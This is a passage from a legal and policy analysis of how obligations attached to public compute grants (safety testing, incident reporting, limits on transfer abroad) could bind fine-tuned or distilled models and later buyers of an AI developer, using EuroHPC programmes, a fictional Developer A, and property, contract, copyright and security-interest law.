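# Binding compute-grant obligations to derivative models, successors and acquirers of AI developers

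## What developers promise in exchange for public compute

A compute grant is computing time that a state gives an AI developer free or below cost, under an agreement with conditions. The developer that signs the agreement is the recipient. An obligation is something the recipient must do or refrain from doing in return, such as publishing the trained model, reporting on the work, or testing the model for dangerous abilities before release. Training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, which is beyond the means of most start-ups and nearly all universities. Governments in the European Union, the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere now supply some of that computing time.

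The agreement binds the company that signed it. But others can copy, alter, imitate, publish or buy the model produced with the computing time, and they can also buy the company. Whether the obligations carry over in each case depends on contract, property and company law, and the answer varies by country and by how the business is sold. Public funders faced the same problem decades ago with patents from research grants.

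Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, use "public compute" for any scheme in which government funds give particular groups access to computing resources. Some states run general-purpose supercomputers, as the US Department of Energy does. Others build clusters specifically for AI, such as Britain's AI Research Resource, support networks of smaller centres, or hand out vouchers that developers spend at commercial cloud companies. A state has more practical control when it owns the machine, because it can lock out a user who breaks the rules without having to get a cloud company to do it. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on users' access, as one guard against private firms capturing the value of the public investment.

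### Weights, and what people make from them

A language model consists mostly of weights (usually called parameters), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with random weights. The computer gives the model a passage of text, measures how badly the model predicted the next word, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. When training ends, the weights are an ordinary file. The winner of the EU's latest AI competition plans a model with about 500 billion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, the file would take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so someone could copy the product of a year's allocation on a state supercomputer and take it away in an afternoon.

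A derivative model is one that someone makes from another model by changing its weights or by training on its outputs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, often only slightly, by training an existing model further for a task or a style. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. This training is usually short and costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. A developer sends the first model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model on them. The developer doesn't need the first model's file, because access through a website can be enough, and the second model has its own new weights.

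An agreement therefore has to define its covered model, the model to which its obligations apply. If it refers only to "the model" that the recipient trains on the state's machines, the parties can later dispute whether a fine-tuned version is still that model. That question is even harder to settle for a distilled version.

Open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download them, normally under a licence that sets out what downloaders may do. States often want it because it spreads the benefit of the grant. It is irreversible in practice, since the developer cannot recall copies that others have already made, so it is in some tension with any other promise that requires the developer to keep control of the weights.

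### Duties that finish and duties that continue

The state loses physical control of a model soon after the computing ends. IZUM, the institute in Maribor, Slovenia, that runs the supercomputer Vega, notifies users one month before a project ends and gives them at most one month afterwards to move their data to their own storage. After that, the operator has no access left to withdraw and doesn't hold the weights unless it kept a copy, so the recipient's remaining obligations rest only on the written agreement.

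This hardly matters for some obligations. If a developer promised to publish a paper and has published it, the state has received what it bargained for, and a later sale of the model doesn't change that.

A promise to report incidents is hard to fulfill after a model is sold. Suppose a developer promises to tell the state whenever its model causes serious harm, and then sells the model. The developer may still owe the reports, but it can't see the incidents because the usage logs and customer complaints now go to the buyer, who promised nothing. A continuing prohibition has a similar weakness. If the developer promises only that it will not itself put the model to some use, a buyer can use the model that way without the developer breaking its promise. To prevent this, the state needs a running obligation, which binds whoever later holds the model as well as the developer that signed.

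A middle group of duties must be performed only once, but some time after the award. A developer that must release its weights a year after the award still owes the release if another company buys the developer in month ten, and the buyer may have bought it precisely because competitors cannot download the weights. One-off duties therefore remain at risk until the recipient has performed them.

### What EuroHPC requires of its users

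The EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). By February 2026, it had procured 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI Factories, which offer computing time and support to companies and researchers (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, get computing time free for innovation projects, while other industrial users can buy it, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Time is measured in GPU hours, each equal to one graphics processor working for one hour. The "Playground" mode is for beginners, and the "Fast Lane" mode provides up to 50,000 GPU hours. The "Large Scale" mode provides more than that, for at most one year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*.

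Developers take on modest obligations in exchange for public compute. In its answers to common questions, EuroHPC JU lists three general commitments for AI Factory users: they acknowledge the resource in related publications, contribute to dissemination events, and submit a report after the allocation ends. The same three appear almost word for word in EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, which addresses users of its supercomputers in general. This is probably because, until the end of 2022, EuroHPC relied on PRACE, a European research-computing partnership that had run a similar process since 2010, to select its users. Such commitments are customary in academic computing, where the state mostly wants credit and evidence that the time was used well. They are an awkward fit for a commercial developer that leaves with a valuable asset.

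EuroHPC JU (2024) set more detailed terms for its call on AI and data-intensive applications, which was open to companies as well as public bodies. The lead researcher had to file a final report, with results, within three months of the end of the project. EuroHPC could publish that report from one year after the allocation ended. Publications had to carry a prescribed acknowledgement that included the project number and the name of the machine. The applicant also committed "to not use the project results for military purposes".

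Most of these duties are short-lived. The lead researcher needed an employment contract running at least three months past the end of the allocation, just long enough to file the report. Under the stated penalty for not filing it, EuroHPC may disqualify future proposals from any member of the research group. This penalty applies to the researchers wherever they work next, but has no effect on the model or on a company that buys the model and never applies for European computing time. It also does little to deter a recipient that doesn't plan to apply again.

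The military promise has no end date, and of the conditions in the 2024 call it comes closest to an obligation that a state would want to attach to the model itself. But the applicant makes this commitment, and the call details do not require it to impose the same restriction on a customer or a buyer. They also do not define "project results", so it is unclear whether a version that a customer has fine-tuned would count.

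Neither the 2024 call details nor the public pages on AI Factories contain a term covering derivative models, a sale of the weights, or a new owner of the recipient. Both refer applicants to an Access Policy and terms of reference, and those documents or an individual agreement could contain a stricter rule. The obligations that EuroHPC lists for applicants also don't include safety testing or incident reporting.

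### The Large AI and Frontier AI Grand Challenges

Besides its standing calls, the EU has held two competitions whose prize was mostly computing time. Their conditions are closer to what a government might demand from a developer of powerful models.

The Large AI Grand Challenge, which opened in November 2023 and drew 94 proposals, required each winner to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters. Four companies won in 2024: Lingua Custodia of France, Textgain of Belgium, Tilde of Latvia, and Unbabel of Portugal, whose owners have since sold it. They shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on two EuroHPC machines, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Each could use 2 million hours over 12 months, according to the European Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*. A fifth company, Multiverse Computing of Spain, later received 800,000 hours on a machine in Barcelona,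 according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

LUMI announced that, in return, the winners "are expected to" release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. CORDIS, the Commission's service for research results, wrote that the teams "will have to" do one or the other. The difference matters in law because a state can enforce a duty but not an expectation. Only the rules and agreements that the winners accepted could settle whether they had a duty.

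Even under the stronger wording, the winners had two options, and both would leave them with something worth selling. A company could publish a paper, keep its weights private and still meet the obligation in full. If it released the weights, the licence would cover only non-commercial use, so the company would keep the commercial rights. Such a licence is not open source by the usual definition, which rules out restrictions on the purpose of use.

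The competition was also open only to single legal entities that were small or medium-sized enterprises, according to AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge*. FASI's *AI-BOOST* (2023), a listing that reproduces part of the 2023 guidelines, adds that projects had to focus exclusively on civil applications. The size requirement applied at entry. A large corporation that could not have entered might buy a winner a year later, and the public descriptions of the competition include no rule for that.

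The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission launched on 13 February 2026, offered a single winner up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) said the challenge was expected to produce open models, widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. Cineca, the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo, listed more specific conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), including open weights and an open architecture, full alignment with the EU's AI Act, and leadership by a private company. Industrial entrants had to be established in the EU and under EU control.

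The winner in June 2026 was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model is to be open source, openly available, and capable in all 24 official EU languages. That October, 葉 (2026) reported in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* that two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer society are partners and that the model should be released in 2027.

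The published licensing conditions require only openness. The announcements do not name a licence, which matters because some licences let anyone fine-tune a model and keep the result closed, while others require people who pass on a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. The announcements also do not specify whether Domyn alone or the consortium's members together will own the weights, and they include no term on transferring the weights or the project.

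The requirement of EU control is the closest thing to a rule about owners. It is a stronger test than company size because it concerns who can direct the developer, which changes in a takeover. But the organisers published it as a condition of entry, and European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* also lists it under eligibility, next to a commitment to "broad community access to resulting models". Neither page includes a consequence for a winner that comes under non-EU control during the training year or afterwards. Since the model is due only in 2027, the developer could conceivably be sold before release, when it would not yet have performed its one-off duty to publish.

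Derivative models are missing too. In October 2026 Domyn released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it had trained on Leonardo. Developers commonly make small models by distilling large ones. If Domyn distilled a small model from EUROPA's, the plural "resulting models" might require that model to be open as well. But the phrase is a weak basis for a claim against a developer that disagreed, and a weaker one against a company that had bought the small model from it. Any firmer term would have to be in the Guide for Applicants, which the organisers told entrants to read, or in the winner's own agreement.

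IndiaAI and Britain's Sovereign AI programme also set conditions, and European practice is about to expand. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) seeks operators for a new class of computing centre, from which public bodies will acquire computing time. The listed deadlines are 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. There is still time to write better terms for the developers that eventually use those centres.

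### An invented example: Developer A and model M

Since no public European programme combines a large grant with published safety duties of the continuing kind, an invented case is more useful than a real one for testing the law. Developer A is a fictional company. Under a compute-grant agreement it trains a language model, M, on a state cluster, using 3×10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If each GPU performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the computing time is

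3×10²⁴ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 7.5×10⁹ GPU-seconds ≈ 2.1 million GPU hours.

"Useful" allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data or for one another, so the assumed rate is roughly 40 per cent of the theoretical top speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A thousand H100s would finish the job in about 87 days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so the budget would train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. The grant is close to the 2 million hours that each of the four main winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge could use, although the older chips in LUMI and Leonardo would do less work in the same time.

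In return Developer A makes three promises:

- It will run safety tests before each release.
- It will report incidents to the state for five years.
- It will not transfer the weights abroad without the state's consent.

In this example, the agreement names only Developer A and model M. It has no clause covering models derived from M or anyone who acquires M or the company. The published European conditions have roughly the same scope.

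Nearly all of the five years of reporting would fall after Developer A had left the cluster, and the company might not need to return. Fine-tuning M with one per cent of its original computing budget, which is generous for most purposes, would take about 21,000 GPU hours, and a funded start-up can rent that much from a commercial cloud. In that case, the state could not enforce the promises by threatening to cut off the company's access to the cluster.

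The promises also fail in different ways. The promise of safety testing before "each release" does not settle whether a fine-tuned version of M that another company puts on the market is a release of M. The reporting duty needs someone who can observe how people use the model, and after a sale that is no longer Developer A. The third promise has a gap too, although it looks the firmest because it concerns a file and a border. The agreement does not define "transfer", so it is unclear whether the promise covers a sale of all Developer A's shares to a foreign company, which would give a foreign parent control of the weights while they stay on the same server.

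## Whether an obligation can attach to a model instead of its developer

Developer A's three promises are personal, so if the company sells M, it still owes them and the buyer owes the state nothing. This follows from privity, the rule that a contract binds only the parties who made it. Legislatures have loosened the rule for benefits. Under Britain's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, for example, an outsider can often claim a benefit that the parties meant it to have. But the act doesn't let the state impose a burden on an outsider such as the buyer.

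Land is the familiar exception, because some promises that landowners make about their land, known as covenants, bind later owners who never agreed to them. A covenant might forbid adding a second storey or require the owner to maintain a wall (both examples come from a property textbook published by CALI). In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), a buyer had promised to keep the garden in London's Leicester Square as a garden, and a later owner who knew of the promise wanted to build there. The judge asked whether someone who buys land with notice of the seller's contract may use it in a way that contradicts that contract, and the Court of Chancery stopped the owner from building.

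The court was applying equity, a body of rules that English judges developed for cases where the ordinary law gave an unfair result. Equity can stop a later owner from doing what a covenant forbids, but it cannot make that owner do something that only a predecessor promised. According to the judgment quoted in legalguide.ie's *Contracts & Title*, that would contradict privity outright. Developer A's promises to test M and to report incidents both require action, and only the promise not to transfer the weights abroad is a prohibition. Even if English courts treated M like a plot of land, two of the three promises would still bind only Developer A. American courts are more willing to enforce covenants that require action, but only when the covenants concern land.

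### What a running obligation needs

The argument that an obligation follows M to a new holder has four premises:

1. The state holds some right in M itself, beyond its contract with Developer A.
2. That right survives a transfer of M.
3. The new holder knew of the right, or had a fair chance to find out.
4. The obligation makes sense as a duty of whoever holds M.

By default the first premise is false. A cloud company doesn't own the models its customers train, and paying for the compute with public money doesn't by itself give the state a right in the model. US agencies hold rights in patents from research they fund because the Bayh-Dole Act and the funding agreements grant those rights. A compute-grant agreement would likewise have to create the state's right, perhaps as part-ownership of the weights, a licence, or a security interest in them. Developer A's agreement creates no such right,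 so the argument fails for M at the first premise.

Whether a right survives a sale depends on what kind of right it is. Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that intellectual property rights, unlike contract rights, can be enforced against anyone. Different wording in the contract doesn't change this. If Developer A "grants the state a right" to be told about incidents, the state still has only a contractual claim against Developer A.

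Notice matters because even some property rights give way to an innocent buyer. The UK Supreme Court treats it as well established that a person who buys trust property in good faith, for value and without notice takes it free of the beneficiary's interest. A buyer of land can search a public register before paying, but no comparable register lists the obligations on AI models. The state therefore depends on the buyer's checks or on a notice stored alongside the weights, and anyone can delete that notice.

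The fourth premise is mostly a matter of drafting. The promise to report incidents can apply to a later holder if it is written for "whoever operates M" instead of "Developer A". The testing promise is harder to convert because it applies before "each release", and a company that uses M only internally may never release anything. Vague wording is also more harmful here than in an ordinary contract, because the later holder took no part in the negotiations and can't know what the parties meant.

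A state might try to satisfy these premises by several legal routes. Two hypothetical sales of M show how far each route reaches. In the first, the buyer's lawyers read the compute-grant agreement before the buyer pays. In the second, the buyer pays a fair price and has never heard of the grant.

### Servitudes on goods

A servitude is a restriction or duty that stays with a piece of property as it changes hands. Courts accept servitudes on land but have disagreed since the 1850s about whether they can attach to movable goods.

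The argument began with *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858), a dispute over a chartered ship. Guildhall Chambers' *Appointments Under Flawed Security* recounts that a merchant chartered the *Allerton* in 1857 to carry coal from the Tyne to Suez. The ship was damaged in the Channel and put in for repairs, and Gibson, who held a mortgage over it, took possession to sell it. Lord Justice Knight Bruce supported an injunction against Gibson and stated a very wide principle. Someone who acquires property knowing that an earlier contract commits it to a particular use may not use it in a way that defeats that contract. If this were reliable law, it would give a state that grants compute much of what it wants.

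Later courts were less willing to enforce such conditions. In 1904 an English court refused to enforce a tobacco maker's minimum price against a shop that knew about it, holding that conditions of this kind do not run with goods. A US appeals court reached the same result in 1907 in a dispute over medicines.

The Privy Council, which heard appeals from across the British Empire, revived the principle in 1925. Dominion Coal had chartered a ship for ten years. After several sales, the ship belonged to a buyer that knew of the charter but refused to honour it. The Privy Council upheld an injunction against using the ship in ways inconsistent with the charter. The headnote of *Lord Strathcona Steamship Co., Ltd. v. Dominion Coal Co., Ltd* (1925) in Lloyd's Law Reports places the buyer in the position of a "constructive trustee", meaning someone whom a court treats as holding property partly for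 another's benefit.

In *Port Line v Ben Line* (1958), an English judge, Diplock J, thought that decision wrong. Ben Line had bought a ship that was under charter to Port Line. The government requisitioned the ship for about three months, and Port Line sued unsuccessfully for the compensation that Ben Line had received. Diplock J added that even if the 1925 decision was right, it applied only to a buyer who actually knew of the charterer's rights when it bought the ship, and it allowed the charterer only to restrain inconsistent use, not to demand performance. MacCormack, in *Privity of Contract*, a case note in the Sydney Law Review, replied that the two disputes raised different questions and that Diplock J had presented his unwillingness to follow the earlier case as if he had no choice. That criticism seems fair, but the limits Diplock J set have had more lasting influence. In *Law Debenture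 Trust v Ural Caspian Oil* (1993), Hoffmann J held that the *De Mattos* principle cannot make a buyer perform the seller's positive promises.

These limits leave little that could bind a buyer of M. An English court might stop the informed buyer from sending the weights abroad, but even that is doubtful, because a ban on transfer is more like the resale conditions that the courts rejected in 1904 than like a charter, which governs how someone uses a ship. The informed buyer would not have to test M or report anything. A buyer that had heard of the grant but never read the agreement would be in much the same position as Ben Line, which knew that a charter existed but had not inspected it. The uninformed buyer would take M free of all three promises. In most US states neither buyer would owe anything on this basis. California is a partial exception. In 1959 a court there held a later buyer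 of damaged fruit salad to a promise to repackage it without the Kraft brand.

All of these cases also concern a physical object that is in one place at a time. An injunction can control the use of a ship, but anyone who holds a weights file can copy it in minutes. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a contractor keep a client's electronic database as security for unpaid fees, because no one can possess a database the way they can possess goods. A court would have to extend the servitude cases beyond physical objects to apply them to weights.

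In *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (1928), Harvard law professor Zechariah Chafee asked why courts treat chattels (movable goods) so differently from land. One explanation he considered was that land changes hands rarely and after an elaborate investigation of title, while goods change hands too quickly for buyers to research old promises. That explanation is weak for a negotiated sale of M, in which the buyer's lawyers may spend weeks on checks, but much stronger for someone who downloads a copy of M from a website.

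Scholars still disagree about whether to relax the rule. In *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, Klerman and Bechtold argue that goods should be able to carry servitudes, with registers to notify buyers and renewal fees to clear out obsolete restrictions. D'Onfro, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, wants courts to refuse to enforce such clauses against remote buyers or, failing that, legislatures to require actual notice. Compute grants are among the better cases for Klerman and Bechtold's proposal because a state awards few large grants and could list them all on one web page.

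### Interference with a contract

A buyer who takes on none of the seller's promises can still be liable to the state, because knowingly causing someone to break a contract is itself a wrong. The rule goes back to *Lumley v Gye* (1853), in which a theatre manager lured an opera singer away from a rival. According to MacCormack, English courts a century later required proof that the defendant knew of the contract, specifically intended it to be broken, and caused actual damage.

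The sale therefore has to break one of Developer A's promises. If an informed foreign buyer takes the weights out of the country without consent, the sale breaks a promise and the state has a good claim. If the buyer is domestic, Developer A breaks no promise by selling, because it never promised to keep M. A domestic buyer that then skips the safety tests doesn't cause Developer A to breach either, at least if the testing promise covers only Developer A's own releases. An agreement could close much of this gap by prohibiting any sale without an assumption agreement, in which the buyer takes on the seller's obligations to the state. An informed buyer that went ahead without one would then be helping to break the prohibition.

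The protection may still end after one sale. In the Ural Caspian litigation, the first buyer of some shares had promised to obtain similar promises from the next buyer, but sold the shares without doing so. The next buyer then resold them, and the Court of Appeal rejected the claim over that resale. Money is also a poor remedy, since the state would struggle to quantify its loss when someone skips a safety test. A buyer who did not know of the contract is not liable, because it could not have intended to interfere with it.

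Another obstacle in the United States is that federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, if it is of a general kind that copyright covers. Henderson and Lemley report that courts in generative AI cases have already dismissed claims for unfair competition and for interference with economic advantage on this ground. A claim over copying and passing on weights is open to the same defence, but a claim over safety testing is less so because it concerns something other than copying.

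### Licence conditions and copyright in weights

Open-source developers use copyright to avoid the privity requirement. Anyone who copies a protected program without permission infringes copyright. A public licence gives everyone permission on certain conditions, so a person who breaks those conditions has no permission, and the copyright holder can sue for infringement without needing a contract. In *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008), a company had copied parts of a free program for controlling model railways and left out the credits that the licence required. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the licence terms were enforceable conditions. Other licence terms are covenants, or contractual promises, and breaking one gives only a contract claim. A duty to report incidents would need careful drafting to count as a condition, since it has little to do with copying.

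This method binds people who need the copyright owner's permission, so it works poorly for an outright sale. If Developer A owns the copyright in M and sells it, the buyer becomes the owner and needs no one's permission. To bind the buyer, the state would have to own the copyright itself and license M to Developer A on conditions. Both buyers would then need a licence from the state, and the uninformed buyer's ignorance would be no excuse, because infringement under US law doesn't depend on knowledge. The state would be in a strong position if copyright protected the weights.

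Copyright may not protect a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley give two reasons. First, copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, no person chooses the individual numbers. Second, copyright excludes methods of operation, and weights are close to being a pure procedure for turning inputs into outputs. The best counter-argument is that courts have protected the ones and zeros of compiled programs since the 1980s, although no one can read them. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, while training has no such original. This seems right for M, though a court could treat the developer's choices as more important than they do. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that there is still no settled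 precedent.

European law offers other possibilities, but none is solid. The EU gives database makers a separate right, but Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, finds it uncertain whether weights have the systematic arrangement that a database needs. A single weight is easy to look up in the file, but the number means nothing to the person who finds it. Britain's copyright act of 1988 protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. For M that would probably be Developer A, which ran the training, rather than the agency that lent it the cluster. In *GEMA v Suno*, a case between a German music-rights society and an AI music company, the Munich I Regional Court examined weights for copyright infringement in July 2026. The ruling, which is not yet final, concerns the rights of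 people whose work went into a model, not those of a state that paid for the training.

Trade secrecy may be more useful than copyright while the weights remain private. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), trade secrecy is the form of protection that applies to weights in the United States. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act counts anyone with a licence in a secret as an owner, so a state that took a licence to M might be able to sue. The informed buyer would be at risk if it got the weights from someone who owed the state a duty to limit their use, while the uninformed buyer would be safe until the state warned it. But secrecy ends when anyone lawfully publishes the weights, so a state that wants open release can't rely on it for long.

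### Exhaustion after a sale

Even a valid patent or copyright gives its owner less control after a sale. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use each one only once. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. In *Impression Products v Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark's sale had exhausted its patent rights in the cartridges, regardless of what the customers had promised or what later buyers knew. Lexmark could still sue its customers for breach of contract, but not Impression Products for patent infringement. Copyright has a similar rule for copies that the owner sells, and in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012) the EU's Court of Justice applied it to downloaded software.

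Suppose the state did hold a patent or copyright that covered M. If it allowed Developer A to sell M subject to restrictions, it would probably lose the right to enforce them as intellectual property against either buyer. This loss, called exhaustion, requires an authorised sale. If the state licensed Developer A to use M but not to sell it, a sale would exhaust nothing, and both buyers could be infringers. States should therefore withhold permission to sell until the buyer has signed an agreement to the restrictions. Exhaustion under copyright also covers only the copy sold. It doesn't let the buyer make new ones, and running a model normally involves copying the weights into a computer's memory.

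### Security interests

A security interest is a right over property that secures an obligation, as a mortgage on a house secures a loan. In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in some form, governs security interests in movable and intangible property. Under the code, a security interest secures "payment or performance of an obligation", so it can back a promise to run safety tests as well as a debt.

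Developer A would sign an agreement that describes M and gives the state a security interest in it to secure the three promises. The state would then file a short public notice in the state where Developer A is incorporated. Under section 9-315, the interest normally continues after a sale unless the state agreed to release it, and it extends to the money that Developer A receives. Because the notice is public, the interest binds the uninformed buyer as well as the informed one. If the state failed to file, a buyer who paid for M without knowing of the interest would take M free of it, but the informed buyer would not. Ship mortgages can also survive a sale. A Canadian court enforced an American lender's mortgage even though the owner had sold the vessel to an innocent purchaser.

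Of the private-law methods, this is the most dependable against a buyer who knew nothing. However, it gives the state a claim on M but no promise from the buyer, so neither buyer would owe any tests or reports. If the agreement treated a missed test as a default no matter who held M, the state could then seize or sell the model, and a buyer that wanted to keep it would have good reason to run the test. The threat is weaker than it would be for a ship, because a buyer that hands over the file may have kept a copy. The state would therefore also need a court order against further use.

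An Article 9 filing normally lapses after five years, so if the government filed at the time of the award, it would have to renew the filing to cover a five-year reporting duty. If the buyer is in another US state, the government usually has one year to file again there. A customer that takes an ordinary non-exclusive licence to M from Developer A is free of the security interest, even if the customer knew about it. A buyer abroad could take the weights to a country whose courts have no reason to respect an American filing.

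Start-ups may resist for the more practical reason that they would find it harder to borrow if the state insisted on ranking ahead of their lenders. Lenders to a young AI company often want first claim on everything it owns, and the model is likely to be its most valuable asset. Priority generally goes to whoever files first. If the state agreed to rank behind the lenders, one of them might seize M and sell it free of the state's interest.

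### A statute

Legislation avoids the problem of privity because a statute can impose a duty on anyone who operates or sells a certain kind of model. The state doesn't need to own anything, and the statute can require positive acts such as testing. Both buyers would have to comply, although a legislature might reasonably give the uninformed one time to do so, or make the duty depend on an entry in a public register. Henderson and Lemley also prefer statutes to private licence terms for restricting harmful uses of AI, partly because elected lawmakers rather than companies would then decide which uses to forbid.

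Existing AI statutes would not require M's buyer to report incidents to the state that paid for M's training. Chae and colleagues note that the safety-disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and those in California's frontier AI law to models trained with more than 10²⁶. M took 3×10²⁴, or 30 per cent of the European threshold and 3 per cent of the Californian one. The buyer would have other duties under the AI Act if it put M on the European market.

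A state that wanted such a duty would have to legislate specifically for models trained with public compute, whatever their size. It should preferably do so before making the awards, since recipients would object to new burdens on models they had already built. It would also have to decide which holders to cover, because a rule is fairly easy to enforce against companies that sell access to M but harder to enforce against everyone with a copy on a laptop. If the buyer moved M to a country with no such law and served only customers there, the statute would have little effect, so the state would still want Developer A's promise not to transfer the weights abroad.

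## Fine-tuned, merged and further-trained models

Whichever legal route ties an obligation to M, the state must be able to show that the model someone holds is M. This is easy for an exact copy, because the two files match bit for bit. But companies usually adapt a model before they use it. Some adaptations leave almost every weight close to its original value, while others change the weights so much that little of the original is recognisable.

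### What happens to the weights

M's 30 billion weights are stored in several hundred large tables of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning starts from those numbers and adjusts all of them by the same procedure as the original training. With 3×10²² operations, or 1 per cent of M's original compute budget, a company could train the model on about 170 billion tokens of new text.

A low-rank adapter changes the model's behaviour without altering the original numbers. Suppose one of M's matrices, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes about 67 million weights. The company leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. Their product has the same shape as W, so the adapted model can use

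W′ = W + BA.

The adapter matrices B and A together hold 262,144 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as the weight matrix W. The company can add BA to W permanently, or it can sell the adapter as a separate small file. That file contains none of the base model M's weights and is useless without M. An agreement that covers only files containing M's weights does not cover the adapter until a customer loads the two together.

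Quantisation stores each weight with less precision. M fills 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and about 15 at four bits. If the permitted values lie 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. This rounding takes little computing and changes almost every weight, but the model behaves nearly the same. A definition of derivative models that required identical weights would therefore not cover a quantised copy.

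Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If one company has fine-tuned M on contracts and another has fine-tuned it on medical notes, a third can average each pair of corresponding weights and may get a model with some of both skills. The models need the same architecture and size, and the method works best when they descend from the same model. Merging takes very little compute compared with training.

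In model expansion, a developer adds layers or neurons to a trained model and then trains the enlarged model. It learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Continued pretraining keeps the model the same size and resumes the original kind of training on additional general text. With 1.2×10²⁴ operations, 40 per cent of M's compute budget, a company could train M on another 6.7 trillion tokens and might give it abilities that Developer A never tested.

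A company can apply several of these methods in turn and leave no record of any. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that uploaders to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, leave more than half of the fields for licence and reuse method empty. They trained classifiers to fill the gaps from each model's tags and its configuration file, a short description of its structure, which raised the number of reuse chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. But the classifiers only predict how someone made a model, and a configuration file can't prove where the weights came from, because developers who independently choose the same structure will have similar files.

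### Ways to decide whether the result is still M

The simplest test is inheritance, under which any model that started from M's weights counts as M. This covers all the methods above, provided the agreement also mentions adapters. The company doing the work knows for certain whether it started from M's weights, and nobody has to measure how much the model has changed. However, the test is too broad. Someone who averages ten models from ten state-funded developers would owe ten sets of duties, and a company that reuses one small component of M in a much larger model would owe the same duties as a company that reuses all of M.

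A compute test compares the operations used to modify M with the operations used to train it. Companies can usually work out both figures from their own records, and small users fall below the threshold. But the state cares about what the model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, sets out two ways to judge how far a modification has changed a model's behaviour. One compares the two models' capability profiles, or their answers to the same individual questions. The other uses proxies such as the compute and data that went into the change. Comparing answers is more direct, but the result depends on the questions. A fine-tune that removes M's refusals to help with weapons might barely change its scores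 in mathematics and translation. The parties to a grant would have to agree on the questions years before anyone knew which abilities mattered, and a developer that knew the questions could train for them.

Purpose is a familiar test in product law, and the EU's AI Act applies it to AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system built for a low-risk use can move into a stricter category when someone repurposes it for a high-risk one. However, the provider largely defines the purpose, because the "intended purpose" comes from its own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Leaving the definition to the provider is tolerable where a new purpose adds duties. If a new purpose ended them, a buyer could escape the grant's obligations by renaming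 M a legal assistant, even though M kept all its other abilities. M also has no single original purpose against which to judge a change.

### The EU's one-third rule

The most developed compute test for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the AI Act, a provider is roughly the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act recognises that modifying a model can create a new one, but it doesn't specify when this makes the modifier a provider.

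According to the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's compute for the modification indicates such a change. The Commission chose a share over a fixed number because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It acknowledged that few modifications so far reach this threshold.

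For M the line is a third of 3×10²⁴, or 1×10²⁴ operations. The table compares it with the inheritance test.

| Change to M | Operations | Share of M's training | Inheritance test | EU one-third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit quantisation | Almost none | About 0% | Covered | Below |
| Average of two fine-tunes of M | Almost none | About 0% | Covered | Below |
| Fine-tuning | 3×10²² | 1% | Covered | Below |
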